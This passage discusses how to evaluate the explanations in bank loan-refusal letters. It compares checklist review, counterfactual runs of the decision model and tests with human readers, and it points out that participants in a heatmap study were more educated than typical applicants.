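Everyone who checks the letter against the list will reach the same answer about whether it addresses inquiries, and software or an employee with a checklist can help. Even an expert cannot tell from the letter whether inquiries affected the model's refusal. Running the model on altered files shows whether they did, and this test does not require anyone to read the letter.

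Only human tests can establish whether the applicant finds the relevant sentence, what she takes it to mean, whether she notices that advice is incomplete, and what she does next. If a language model predicts the bank's decisions correctly after reading the letter, the information must be of some use to a capable reader, but the applicant may be unable to extract it. Ratings are also appropriate for measuring whether she feels fairly treated, because that is a matter of her own opinion.

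The participants have to resemble the intended readers. Everyone in the heatmap study had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half of those given accurate heatmaps still got fewer than 80% of their predictions right. A bank that tested its refusal letters on a similarly educated group could overestimate how many of its applicants would know what to do next.
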